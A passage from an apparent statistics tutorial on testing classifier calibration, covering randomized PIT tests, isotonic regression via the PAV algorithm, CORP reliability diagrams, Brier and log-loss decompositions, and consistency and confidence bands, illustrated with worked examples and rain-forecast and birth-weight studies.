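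Randomization also adds noise. If the classifier were calibrated, the variance of Ĝ(0.1) would be 0.09/n, and nearly half of it would come from V. This noise wouldn't matter if we kept each prediction with its Z, because Z lies above 1 − p exactly when the label is 1, so we could recover every label. Once we pool the Z values, we can't recover the labels, because a Z of 0.05 could come from a prediction of 0.1 that was right or a prediction of 0.9 that was wrong.

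The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test loses still more power because it uses one limit for the whole curve. That limit is 2.7 standard deviations of Ĝ(u) at u = 0.5 but 4.5 at u = 0.1, where this classifier's error is greatest. The three-bar test in the table avoids this problem by cutting the histogram at the right places, but choosing those places requires knowing which predictions the classifier makes. Even with the right cuts, it needs more than twice as many labels as the direct test.

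### Different verdicts from the same data

Suppose the 0.1/0.9 classifier has made 600 predictions, 300 at each value, and the observed frequencies are exactly 0.2 and 0.8. If we keep these labels and redraw only V, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test rejects uniformity in roughly half of the redraws. The direct statistic does not depend on V, and for the same data it is 67, far above the critical value of 5.99.

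*Assessment of Regression Models with Discrete Outcomes Using Quasi-Empirical Residual Distribution Functions* (2019) shows the same problem in a simulated data set of 100 small counts, where two sets of random numbers produced diagnostic plots that led to quite different conclusions. The problem fades as the sample grows or as the outcome takes more distinct values, but a two-class label has only two values, the fewest an outcome can have. It is safer to fix the random seed before running the randomized test, because redrawing V and keeping the most striking result makes false alarms more likely.

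Averaging over several draws of V reduces the noise. *New goodness-of-fit diagnostics for conditional discrete response models* proves that, under a correct model, the variance with M draws per case is 1/M times the one-draw variance plus (1 − 1/M) times the variance of the nonrandomized version, which averages over V exactly. For a calibrated classifier that predicts 0.1 and 0.9 equally often, the variance at u = 0.1 is 0.090/n with one draw, 0.050/n with ten and 0.046/n with exact averaging.

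The averaged curve F̄(u) needs its own critical values because it varies less than the n independent uniform values assumed by the limit of 1.36/√n. For the 0.1/0.9 classifier, F̄ is made of straight lines that meet at 0.1 and 0.9, so its largest departure from the diagonal is always at one of those two points. The correct 5% limit is about 0.48/√n for this classifier and about 0.98/√n for one that predicts 0.5 every time. With a limit of 1.36/√n, the test would almost never reject a calibrated classifier, but it would miss many miscalibrated ones. With the correct limit, the 0.1/0.9 classifier's departure of 0.044 becomes significant at about 115 labels instead of 940.

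Simulation gives the correct limit for any set of predictions. Each repetition keeps the predictions fixed, draws a new label for each case with probability p_i of class 1, and records the largest distance between F̄ and the diagonal. After several thousand repetitions, the 95th percentile of these distances is the limit. *New goodness-of-fit diagnostics for conditional discrete response models* uses a similar bootstrap for models fitted to the data under test. It refits the model to each simulated set of labels because estimating the parameters also changes the distribution of the statistic.

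### Dependent cases and reused training data

The ordinary limits assume independent cases. Suppose a spam filter's 1,000 test messages come from 100 mailings, and the ten messages in each mailing have the same prediction and the same label. The 1,000 messages carry only as much information about calibration as 100 independent ones, so a test that uses n = 1,000 will reject calibrated filters far too often. We could keep one message from each mailing, or resample whole mailings to estimate the variability. Säilynoja and colleagues likewise recommend thinning autocorrelated samples before a test.

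Shared estimation error can also make PIT values dependent. Lis studies financial risk models whose PIT values come from ranking each new observation within a finite sample of earlier ones. If every new observation uses the same reference sample, errors in that sample affect all the values in the same way and don't average out. The typical distance from the diagonal then grows from √(1/m) to √(1/m + 1/n), where m is the number of new observations and n is the size of the reference sample. When m = n, a nominal 5% Kolmogorov-Smirnov test rejects a correct model about 31% of the time. Using a separate, independent reference sample for each observation largely removes the problem. A rolling window of recent observations instead makes the values too evenly spread.

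Testing a classifier on its training data is a more basic mistake. A classifier that has memorized its training labels predicts 1 for every training case in class 1 and 0 for every training case in class 0. Z then equals V on those cases, so Z is exactly uniform and the classifier passes the test, however badly it predicts new cases. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (Pion and Vazquez, 2025) describes the same failure in models that fit their training data exactly. Their prediction intervals contain every training value at every confidence level, which gives no information about coverage elsewhere.

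Less extreme overfitting pulls the predictions towards the training outcomes. Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues (2025) warn in *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* that the PIT values then tend to lie too close to 0.5, which makes a model look underconfident on its training data even if it is overconfident on new cases.

The cleanest solution is to test on labelled cases that were not used for training or tuning. The classifier is a fixed function once training is over, so if the test cases are independent draws, their randomized PIT values are also independent and the usual limiting distributions apply.

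When labels are too scarce to set some aside, leave-one-out prediction can instead predict each case from a model fitted to all the others, so a case's own label can't affect its prediction. But any two of these models share nearly all of their data, so the resulting values are dependent. *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (Tesso and Vehtari, 2026) shows that this dependence makes the distribution curve vary less than it would for independent values. The ordinary bands are then too wide. The effect grows with the model's complexity relative to the number of cases.

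Tesso and Vehtari measured the effect with a flexible regression model that was close to the true process, using 5,000 simulated data sets for each of six settings. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test should have rejected 5% of the data sets, but it rejected between 0 and 0.2%. A test that rejects this rarely also misses real faults. Their alternatives calculate a p-value for each PIT value or each position in the sorted sample, then combine the p-values with a formula whose extreme results depend little on correlations among them. One version, PIET-C, rejected between 4.7% and 5.2% of the data sets. It was less successful at detecting a wrong model for binomial data, which Tesso and Vehtari attribute to a modest loss of power from randomization.

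### When a PIT test is still useful

The transform puts different kinds of outcome on a common scale. A hospital might predict whether a patient will return within a month (a two-class label), how many visits the patient will make (a count) and how many days the next stay will last (a continuous outcome). Correct predictions give uniformly distributed values for all three. Feng, Sadeghpour and Li (2017), in *Randomized Predictive P-values*, recommend randomized values for this reason, and convert them to a normal scale so that analysts can read them like the residuals of an ordinary regression. The hospital could use the same plot and bands for all its models.

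A PIT test also needs no bins on the prediction axis. The direct test was easy for the 0.1/0.9 classifier because its cases fall into two groups. Many classifiers give almost every case a different probability, so the direct test would have to group nearby predictions, with the same drawbacks as the bins in an ECE estimate. More groups also raise the critical value. With ten groups and errors that still add n/9 to the statistic, the number of labels needed rises from 54 to about 165. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test and the bands avoid grouping, but so does isotonic regression, which keeps each label next to its prediction. Säilynoja and colleagues (2025) favour isotonic regression for two-class labels.

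## Isotonic regression and the calibration curve

When nearly every case has a different prediction, the label frequency at each prediction is almost always 0 or 1, so a reliability diagram has to group cases with similar predictions. The traditional method divides the probability axis into bins. Isotonic regression instead uses the labels to form the groups, assuming that q(p) never decreases as p increases.

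### How the bins change the diagram

The table groups eight cases in three ways. Their predictions run from 0.1 to 0.8 in steps of 0.1, and their labels, in the same order, are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1.

| Bins | Observed frequencies, from left to right | Estimated ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Two, cut between 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Five of width 0.2, edge values in the lower bin | 0.5, 0, 0.5, 1, (empty) | 0.25 |
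| Five of width 0.2, edge values in the upper bin | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.15 |

The classifier looks nearly calibrated with two bins, since the average predictions are 0.25 and 0.65, but poorly calibrated with five. The last two rows differ only in which bin includes predictions that fall exactly on an edge, yet one diagram dips to zero and the other never decreases.

Eight labels are too few to draw conclusions from, but the problem also affects real forecasts. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, examined daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, over 92 days in 2016. For one forecasting method, they drew the reliability diagram with 9, 10 and 11 bins of equal width, and the three diagrams differed drastically. The ten-bin diagram had a sharp spike, which they attribute to noise in small or thinly filled bins. Using bins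 with equal numbers of cases doesn't remove the instability, because many cases can share a forecast value that lies on a bin edge.

Wide bins are more stable but can hide errors. Silva Filho and colleagues redraw the 1920 rain forecasts with only two bins. Rain followed 25 (29%) of the 86 forecasts below 50%, and the average forecast in that bin was about 28%. These figures nearly match even though rain followed 53% of the forecasts between 40% and 49%.

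An analyst can also try several sets of bins and report the most flattering one. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) quotes a warning by Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues that this freedom "enables the analyst to fudge results (whether purposefully or unintentionally)".

### Isotonic regression and the PAV algorithm

Sort the cases so that p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ pₙ. Isotonic regression finds the fitted values r₁, …, rₙ that minimize

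Σ (yᵢ − rᵢ)² subject to r₁ ≤ r₂ ≤ … ≤ rₙ.

Cases with the same prediction must share a fitted value, so we first replace their labels with the average label and weight it by the number of cases. The fit then depends only on the order of the predictions, so squaring every prediction would leave the fitted values unchanged.

The pool-adjacent-violators (PAV) algorithm, which Ayer and colleagues published in 1955, solves this problem exactly. Zadrozny and Elkan introduced it to classifier calibration in 2002. The algorithm has four steps.

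1. Put each case in its own block, and give the block the value of its label.
2. Find two neighbouring blocks in which the left value is higher than the right one.
3. Merge them, and set the value of the new block to the average of all its labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no two neighbouring blocks are out of order.

In the eight-case example, the label 1 at prediction 0.2 comes before the label 0 at 0.3, so the algorithm merges them into a block with value 1/2. The next label, at 0.4, is 0, which is below 1/2, so it joins the block and lowers the value to 1/3. The 1 at 0.5 is above 1/3 and stays out of that block, but a 0 follows it at 0.6, so the algorithm merges those two into a block with value 1/2. The block values now never decrease as the prediction rises, so the algorithm stops.

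| Prediction | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Running total of labels | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Fitted value | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

Merging is the right response to a violation because the error in a block grows as its fitted value moves away from the block's average. If the left average is higher than the right one, the constraint rules out using both. The smallest change that satisfies the constraint lowers the left value and raises the right one until they meet, and the best common value is the average of all the labels in the two blocks. Brümmer and du Preez (2013) prove this step in *The PAV algorithm optimizes binary proper scoring rules*. There are at most n − 1 merges, and their order doesn't affect the answer. Once the cases are sorted, an efficient program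 takes time proportional to n.

Each fitted value is the fraction of labels equal to 1 in its block, so the blocks are bins whose number and edges come from the data. The example has four blocks, with one, three, two and two cases. Rossellini, Barber and colleagues (2026), in *An analysis of binary isotonic regression*, calculate the largest possible number of distinct fitted values. The average of b labels is a fraction a/b, and few different fractions have small denominators, so many distinct values require many large blocks. For a large number of labels n, the maximum is about 0.88 n^(2/3). With 1,000 labels, their formula gives at most 89 distinct values.

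This averaging also makes the fitted values perfectly calibrated on the labels used to fit them. Berta, Bach and Jordan (2023) state this as a calibration error of exactly zero in *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression*. This holds even if the labels are coin tosses, so it is no evidence that the fitted values will be calibrated on new cases. We check the original classifier by comparing its predictions with the fitted values.

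### The min-max formula and the cumulative sums

We can also write down any fitted value without running the algorithm. If ȳ(i, j) is the average label of cases i to j, then

r_k = min over j ≥ k of [max over i ≤ k of ȳ(i, j)].

For each right end j, we find the left end i that gives the highest average, and then take the lowest of these maxima. For the fourth case in the example, the right ends 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 give maxima of 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and 3/5. The lowest is 1/3, the value PAV found.

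The formula is easier to understand from a plot of the points (k, S_k), starting from (0, 0), where S_k is the sum of the first k labels. The average label in any run of consecutive cases is the slope of the line from the point just before the run to the point at its end. A string pulled tight underneath the points, from the first to the last, traces their greatest convex minorant, which is the highest curve that never bends downwards and never rises above any of the points. The isotonic fit for case k is the slope of this curve between k − 1 and k.

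In the example, the string has corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (4, 1), (6, 2) and (8, 4), with slopes of 0, 1/3, 1/2 and 1 between them. The point (2, 1) lies above the string because the path through it would rise steeply and then level off. This decrease in slope is a violation in PAV, and merging the blocks removes the corner. Gao, Parameswaran and Peng (2015), in *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting*, compute isotonic regression this way, as the convex hull of cumulative sums.

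### The CORP reliability diagram

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan proposed using the PAV fit as the reliability diagram. They call the method CORP, for "consistent, optimally binned, reproducible and PAV-based". The diagram plots each fitted value against the original prediction and joins the points with straight lines. Each horizontal stretch is a block, and its height is the observed frequency in that block. The method has no settings to choose, so two analysts with the same data will draw the same curve.

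In the example, the curve is below the diagonal at a prediction of 0.1, where its value is 0. It is above the diagonal at 0.2 and 0.3, below it at 0.4 and 0.6, and above it at 0.7 and 0.8. With only eight labels, chance could easily produce these departures, which is why the CORP software adds bands.

At Niamey, the raw forecasts came from an ensemble of 52 weather simulations, and the forecast probability was the share of simulations with rain. PAV assigned a probability of 12.5% to all forecasts between 9/52 and 20/52, or about 17% to 38%, and 48.1% to those between 21/52 and 42/52, or about 40% to 81%. The calibration curve lies mostly below the diagonal in both ranges, so the ensemble predicted rain too often. In the second range, a forecast of 80% gave no more reason to expect rain than one of 45% over these 92 days.

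CORP also estimates the three parts of a mean score: miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty. Let S̄ be the mean score of the original predictions under some proper scoring rule, S̄_C the mean score of the PAV values, and S̄_R the score of a constant prediction equal to the overall frequency of class 1. Then

S̄ = (S̄ − S̄_C) − (S̄_R − S̄_C) + S̄_R.

The first bracket (miscalibration) measures how much recalibration would improve the predictions, and the second (discrimination) how much better the recalibrated predictions are than a constant.

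For the eight cases, the original predictions have a Brier score of 0.205. The PAV values score 0.146 and the constant prediction of 0.5 scores 0.250, so the split is 0.205 = 0.059 − 0.104 + 0.250. The same fitted values also give a split under other scoring rules.

| Scoring rule | Mean score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.205 | 0.059 | 0.104 | 0.250 |
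| Log loss | 0.596 | 0.184 | 0.281 | 0.693 |
| Misclassification rate | 0.313 | 0.063 | 0.250 | 0.500 |

(The misclassification rate counts a prediction of exactly 0.5 as half an error.)

Neither miscalibration nor discrimination can be negative. The monotonicity constraint allows both the original predictions and a constant prediction, so the best monotone fit must score at least as well as either. Dimitriadis and colleagues show that these guarantees can fail with other recalibration methods.

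Dawid's older version of the split recalibrates each distinct prediction separately, with no monotonicity constraint. This works for the 0.1/0.9 classifier, and CORP gives the same answer because the observed frequencies are in increasing order. But if all predictions are different, each recalibrated value is that case's label and S̄_C is 0. The eight-case classifier would then have a miscalibration of 0.205, its entire Brier score, and perfect discrimination. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, reject the analogous split for continuous outcomes as degenerate for the same reason. The monotonicity constraint prevents this by forcing out-of-order labels to share a value.

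The split is most useful for comparing forecasts. These are the Brier scores of four methods at Niamey.

| Forecast | Mean score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 |
| Climatology (past frequencies) | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.244 |
| Statistically corrected ensemble | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.244 |
| Statistical model without the ensemble | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 |

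The raw ensemble scored worse than the constant prediction, at 0.266 against 0.244. It separated wet days from dry ones better than climatology did, but miscalibration worsened its score. The statistical correction removed most of that miscalibration but also lost some discrimination. After PAV recalibration, the raw ensemble would have scored 0.200 on these days and the corrected ensemble 0.214. Those figures are optimistic because PAV used the outcomes from the same days.

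The size of the miscalibration term depends on the scoring rule. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* compares solar flare forecasts, including one from the Korean Space Weather Agency. That forecast's miscalibration was only 0.007 under the Brier score but infinite under the log loss, because the forecast assigned zero probability to an outcome that occurred.

### Why one fit is optimal for every proper scoring rule

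The definition of isotonic regression uses squared error, but the same fitted values also minimize the log loss and every other proper score among monotone fits. To see why, suppose we make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to move an email to the junk folder, and act when the predicted probability is above a threshold θ. If a false alarm has loss θ and a miss has loss 1 − θ, acting has the lower expected loss exactly when the true probability is above θ.

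If the fitted values never decrease, we act on all cases after some position k and on none before it. The misses are the labels equal to 1 among the first k cases, and there are S_k of them. The false alarms are the labels equal to 0 among the rest. The total cost is

(1 − θ)S_k + θ[(n − k) − (Sₙ − S_k)] = S_k − θk + θ(n − Sₙ).

The last term does not depend on k, so the best position is the one that minimizes S_k − θk. In the plot of cumulative sums, raise a line of slope θ from below until it touches a point. It first touches at a corner of the string, where the slope changes from less than θ to more than θ. The isotonic fit crosses θ at that same position, so it gives the cheapest decisions for this threshold. (If a stretch of the string has slope exactly θ, all positions along it cost the same.)

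The same argument, with the same string, works for every θ. Every proper score for a two-class label is a weighted average of these decision costs over different thresholds, apart from technical exceptions and terms that do not depend on the prediction. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, and the log loss gives more weight to those near 0 and 1. A fit that minimizes the cost at every threshold also minimizes any weighted average of the costs.

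If a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a miss has a loss of 3, for instance, θ is 1/4. In the eight-case example, acting on the original predictions above 1/4 produces three false alarms and misses the event at 0.2, for a total loss of 6. The PAV fit raises the value at 0.2 to 1/3, so we also act on that case, and the total loss falls to 3. Gao and colleagues prove that recalibration by PAV never increases this kind of loss on the data used for the fit.

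Ayer and colleagues' original result covered the log loss, and later proofs extended it to other convex scores. Brümmer and du Preez completed the proof for non-convex scores, such as the misclassification cost at a fixed threshold, which jumps when a prediction crosses the threshold. A single PAV fit can therefore be the benchmark for every user of a classifier, whatever costs they assign to errors. However, it is the best monotone recalibration only for the labels used to fit it, and new labels would produce a different one.

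### The convex hull of the ROC curve

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve is the usual plot of discrimination. It plots the hit rate (the share of class 1 cases with predictions above a threshold) against the false alarm rate (the same share for class 0) as the threshold falls from 1 to 0. A curve closer to the top left corner means better discrimination. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a random class 1 case has a higher prediction than a random class 0 case, with ties counting one half.

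Fawcett and Niculescu-Mizil (2007), in *PAV and the ROC Convex Hull*, showed that PAV recalibration is equivalent to replacing the ROC curve with its convex hull, the tightest outward-bending curve that lies on or above it. This again follows from the plot of cumulative sums. If we act on all cases after position k, the hit rate is (Sₙ − S_k)/n₁ and the false alarm rate is [(n − k) − (Sₙ − S_k)]/n₀, where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of cases in the two classes. Both are linear in k and S_k, so the ROC curve is the plot of cumulative sums after stretching, tilting and flipping. These operations keep straight lines straight, so the string pulled tight below the sums becomes the ROC curve's convex hull. Berta and colleagues give this proof, and Tcheuko and Samuelson (2013), in *Properties of the Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood ROC Model*, prove the result directly.

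For the eight cases, the hull runs through the points (0, 0), (0, 0.5), (0.25, 0.75), (0.75, 1) and (1, 1), with the false alarm rate first. Each segment corresponds to one PAV block. If a block has fitted value r, its segment has slope

[r/(1 − r)] × (n₀/n₁).

Here the classes are the same size, so the block with r = 1/3 gives a slope of 1/2 and the block with r = 1/2 gives a slope of 1.

Recalibration increases the AUC from 0.75 to 0.84. A monotone map cannot reverse the order of any two cases, but it can create ties. The event at 0.2 ranked below the non-events at 0.3 and 0.4 and now ties with them, so two pairs that were wrongly ordered each count as half correct. Tcheuko and Samuelson find that the AUC of the hull is biased upwards relative to the usual estimate, but has a lower variance and may be closer to the true value.

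The ROC curve also gives a reason to expect a monotone calibration curve. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) proves that a ROC curve is concave (its slope never increases from left to right) exactly when q(p) never decreases. If q(p) decreased somewhere, a higher prediction could mean a lower chance of the event, and it would no longer make sense to act on all cases above a threshold. *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (2026) notes that the ROC curve's hull is the best curve attainable if we can also choose at random between thresholds, so we could avoid the loss from a dent in the ROC curve.

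### When the calibration curve is not monotone

Dimitriadis and colleagues argue that non-decreasing frequencies are natural, and that practitioners routinely dismiss decreasing estimates as artefacts. If a forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain on some days and 60% on others, we expect rain more often on the 60% days. This assumption is weaker than calibration, because every calibrated classifier satisfies it and so do many badly miscalibrated ones, including the 0.1/0.9 classifier. If a classifier violates it, the PAV curve no longer estimates q(p).

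With unlimited data, the plot of cumulative sums becomes a smooth curve or a chain of straight lines whose slope at each prediction is q(p). Gao and colleagues show that the PAV fit approaches the slopes of the string below this curve. If q never decreases, the string follows the curve and the fit recovers q exactly. Where q decreases, the string is straight, and the fit is constant along that straight segment, equal to the average of q over it.

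Such an error cannot disappear completely. If the fit lies on the diagonal, it equals p at every prediction. Different predictions then have different fitted values, so no straight stretch of the string covers more than one prediction. The string must follow the curve everywhere, which means that q(p) equals the fit, and so equals p. With unlimited data, the PAV curve therefore lies on the diagonal only if the classifier is calibrated.

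The error can still look smaller than it is. Suppose a classifier predicts 0.4 and 0.6 equally often, and the true frequencies are 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. Each prediction is off by 0.2. The frequencies are in the wrong order, so PAV merges the two groups and assigns 0.5 to both, which makes the apparent error 0.1 instead of 0.2.

The score decomposition changes as well. With the true frequencies, the classifier's Brier score of 0.28 splits into 0.04 − 0.01 + 0.25, while CORP splits it into 0.03 − 0 + 0.25. CORP understates the miscalibration by a quarter and gives zero discrimination, although the two groups differ. Someone who knew about the reversal could make the classifier perfectly calibrated by swapping its predictions.

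In a more extreme case, the predictions are 0.49 and 0.51 and the true frequencies are 0.7 and 0.3. The PAV fit is again 0.5 for both, so the apparent error is 0.01, although each prediction is off by 0.21. With any realistic number of labels, the diagram would look almost perfect.

The randomized PIT does not assume monotonicity. For the predictions 0.4 and 0.6, the density of Z is 1.08 up to 0.4, 0.67 between 0.4 and 0.6, and 1.08 above 0.6. The two steps in this density show the full errors of +0.2 and −0.2. When there are only a few distinct predictions, plotting the observed frequency of each one next to the PAV curve is even simpler.

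*A Decision-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Likelihood Ratio Methods* (2026) describes PAV as systematically understating the loss from miscalibration. The monotonicity constraint does have this effect, because the best monotone map cannot score better than the best unrestricted one. But in a finite sample, PAV also fits noise in the labels, which raises the estimate. Even for a calibrated classifier, whose true miscalibration loss is zero, the PAV estimate is almost always above zero.

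Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2014), in *Binary Classifier Calibration*, give an example in which the monotonicity assumption fails badly. They trained a linear support vector machine, which separates classes with a straight boundary, on simulated data that no straight boundary could separate. Its AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing, and its ECE was 0.28. Isotonic regression increased the ECE to 0.35. Histogram binning, which replaces each prediction with the observed frequency in its bin and allows those frequencies to fall as the score rises, reduced the ECE to 0.07 and raised the AUC to 0.84. The scores therefore contained plenty of information about the classes, but the frequency of the positive class did not rise steadily with the score. With a curved boundary that suited the data, isotonic regression brought the ECE to 0.00.

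In the linear example, isotonic regression improved the root mean squared error from 0.50 to 0.46 but made the ECE worse. *Doubly robust inference via calibration* (2024) argues that isotonic regression does no harm even when the true relation is not monotone, because it can always leave the predictions unchanged. But this ensures only that the score the fit minimizes will not get worse on the calibration data.

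A long horizontal stretch in a CORP diagram may mean that the classifier cannot distinguish the cases in that range, or that higher predictions there go with lower frequencies (a reversal). The labels that produced the stretch cannot show which explanation is right, because PAV selects blocks in which the left part has an average at least as high as the right part. Almost every block therefore shows some apparent reversal, even when q(p) increases. A fair check for a reversal splits the stretch in two and compares the frequencies in the two halves on new labels.

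## Sampling error and guarantees for the isotonic curve

Even a calibrated classifier has an isotonic curve that deviates from the diagonal, because PAV fits the random variation in the sample's labels. To interpret the curve, we need to know how far it would deviate by chance and how closely its values would match the outcome frequencies in new cases.

### Calibration on the labels used for the fit

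PAV's fitted values are calibrated on the labels used to fit them because each is the average label in its block. In *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions*, Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel (2026) prove that a method is perfectly calibrated on its own data if and only if it groups the cases into bins and gives each bin its average label. Regression trees, which split cases into groups by their features, also do this.

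This in-sample calibration can be misleading at the ends of the curve. Whatever the other labels are, PAV gives the case with the lowest prediction a fitted value of 0 if its label is 0, and the case with the highest prediction a fitted value of 1 if its label is 1. Suppose all predictions differ and the labels are fair coin tosses, unrelated to the predictions. Each of these outcomes then occurs half the time, so in three-quarters of samples PAV gives at least one case a probability of exactly 0 or 1, although every true probability is ½.

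Because of the same flexibility, a calibrated classifier almost always gets a positive miscalibration term. The term is zero only if the observed frequencies match the predictions exactly. Suppose a classifier predicts 0.2 for 50 cases and 0.8 for another 50, and these are the true probabilities. An exact match requires 10 events in the first group and 40 in the second, which happens in about 2% of samples. The miscalibration term of the Brier score averages 0.0032, and the ECE estimated from the curve averages 0.045, although both true values are 0. With 10,000 labels, the averages fall to 0.00003 and 0.0045.

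Dimitriadis and colleagues report that the mean squared error of the isotonic curve falls at a rate of 1/n when the predictions take only a few distinct values, but at the slower rate of n^(−2/3) when they are continuous.

Sampling noise can make a worse classifier look better calibrated. If we predict 0.5 for all 100 cases in the example, the estimated ECE averages 0.032, compared with 0.045 if we predict the true probabilities. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, 2025) finds that all earlier calibration measures reward misreporting on a random sample. It proposes the averaged two-bin calibration error, whose expected value is lowest when the classifier predicts the true probabilities.

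### Consistency bands and confidence bands

A consistency band shows how much the curve would vary if the classifier were calibrated. To draw one, we keep the predictions, give each case a new label that is 1 with its predicted probability, and refit the curve. We repeat this many times, and the band at each prediction covers the middle 90% or 95% of the fitted values. The band lies around the diagonal, and a curve outside it is evidence of miscalibration.

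A confidence band around the estimated curve gives a range for the true frequency q(p). One way to draw it is to repeat the same simulation with the PAV values as the label probabilities instead of the original predictions.

The 0.1/0.9 classifier shows how a consistency band differs from a confidence interval. Suppose it predicts 0.1 for 300 cases and 60 of them belong to class 1, a frequency of 0.2. The 95% consistency band at 0.1 runs from about 0.07 to 0.13, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap. A 95% confidence interval for the true frequency runs from about 0.16 to 0.25, which excludes 0.1 and also gives a likely range for the error, about 0.06 to 0.15.

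Dimitriadis and colleagues use consistency bands by default because the usual question is whether chance could explain the gap between the curve and the diagonal. Another advantage of these bands is that if the classifier is calibrated, we know the probability of every label, so simulating labels reproduces the real sampling variation. A confidence band has to start from estimated probabilities, and resampling methods are known to be unreliable for isotonic regression, even in large samples.

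The CORP software simulates consistency bands for up to 1,000 cases, or up to 5,000 if there are at most 50 cases per distinct prediction. Otherwise it uses large-sample theory. With few distinct predictions, the curve's error shrinks like n^(−1/2), where n is the number of labeled cases, so halving the width of a band takes four times as many labels. With continuous predictions, the error shrinks like n^(−1/3), so halving the width takes eight times as many.

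Both kinds of band assume independent cases, and their coverage level applies to each prediction separately. Suppose a calibrated classifier makes ten distinct predictions, far enough apart that PAV doesn't merge them. The chance that its curve stays inside a 95% band at all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so leaving the band at one prediction is weak evidence of miscalibration.

To test calibration overall, we can compare the observed miscalibration term with its values in the same simulations. If the 0.1/0.9 classifier were calibrated, its Brier miscalibration would be below 0.0054 in about 95% of samples of 100 cases. If the true frequencies are 0.2 and 0.8, the miscalibration averages 0.013. For this classifier, the comparison is equivalent to the direct chi-square test.

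### Confidence bands with guaranteed coverage

In *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions*, Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues (2022) construct confidence bands that contain the whole calibration curve with at least the stated probability. The guarantee holds for any sample size and requires only that the labels are independent and the curve q(p) never decreases.

If q never decreases, then in any run of neighbouring cases sorted by prediction, every case has at least as high a probability of class 1 as the first. The run therefore tends to contain at least as many events as it would if all its cases had the first one's probability. This means that an upper confidence limit for a single binomial probability, calculated from the whole run, is valid for the first case and for every case with a lower prediction. By the same reasoning, the lower limit is valid for the last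 case and for every case with a higher prediction.

The method calculates these limits for every possible run. At each prediction it keeps the lowest upper limit and the highest lower limit that apply. With N distinct predictions there are (N² + N)/2 runs and two limits for each, so an overall error rate of 5% allows each limit an error rate of 0.05/(N² + N). With two distinct predictions, the interval for the group with 60 events in 300 cases widens only slightly, from 0.16–0.25 to about 0.15–0.26. With 1,000 distinct predictions, the error rate per limit is 1 in 20 million, which puts each limit about 5.3 standard errors from the observed frequency instead of the usual 1.96.

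This makes the bands very conservative. In simulations at the 95% level, their average coverage was above 99.8% in every monotone setting. Dimitriadis and colleagues say the bands are usefully narrow only with at least 5,000 cases. The bands are narrowest where the true frequency is near 0 or 1, which helps with rare events.

If q decreases somewhere, the upper limit can fall below the lower one. Such a crossing is evidence against monotonicity, so the bands can be used to test for the reversals that PAV hides. The test needs a lot of data. For a simulated curve that dropped from 0.64 to 0.36 in the middle of its range, it detected the reversal in 14% of samples with 1,024 cases and 81% of those with 2,048. When the drop was only from 0.54 to 0.46, it needed 32,768 cases to reach 89%.

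### Showing that miscalibration is small

A calibration test may fail to reject because there is too little data. Suppose the 0.1/0.9 classifier has predicted 0.1 for only 27 cases, of which 5 belong to class 1. The observed frequency of 0.19 is inside the 95% consistency band of 0 to 0.22, but an exact 95% confidence interval for the true frequency runs from about 0.06 to 0.38. The data are therefore compatible with perfect calibration and also with a true frequency almost four times the predicted one.

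Large samples cause the opposite problem. If a classifier predicts 0.5 for a million cases and the true frequency is 0.505, the gap is ten standard errors, so a test will reject calibration even though an error of half a percentage point hardly matters for most purposes.

To show that miscalibration is small, we have to choose a tolerance ε and test the hypothesis that the error exceeds ε at some prediction. We can reject that hypothesis if a confidence band for the whole curve stays within ε of the diagonal. We can't use a consistency band this way, because we construct it by assuming calibration.

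Dimitriadis and colleagues tried their bands on models that predict whether a baby will weigh less than 2,500 grams at birth. They used records of almost 3.9 million U.S. births in 2017, fitted three models, and kept a million births for testing. The Hosmer-Lemeshow test, which groups the predictions into bins and applies a chi-square test, rejected all three models with p-values of practically zero.

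The first model's band contained the diagonal everywhere. At a predicted risk of 5%, the band for the true frequency ran from 4.6% to 6.7%. We can therefore be confident that the error there is below two percentage points, but not that it is below one. The second model's upper and lower bounds crossed for predictions between 0.1% and 2.7%, which is evidence that a higher predicted risk did not always mean a higher true risk. The third model was miscalibrated for predicted risks below 10%, the range that probably matters most to doctors.

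The two methods' results for the first model are consistent. With a million births, the Hosmer-Lemeshow test can detect a very small error, and the band puts an upper bound on that error.

### Isotonic curves in two applied studies

Säilynoja and colleagues recommend isotonic curves with consistency bands for checking Bayesian models of two-class outcomes. Their example uses data on cockroaches caught in traps in city apartments, and the models predict whether a trap will catch any. The simplest model gives every apartment the same probability. The second is a negative binomial regression, a standard model for counts. The third extends the second with a separate component for the probability of catching none.

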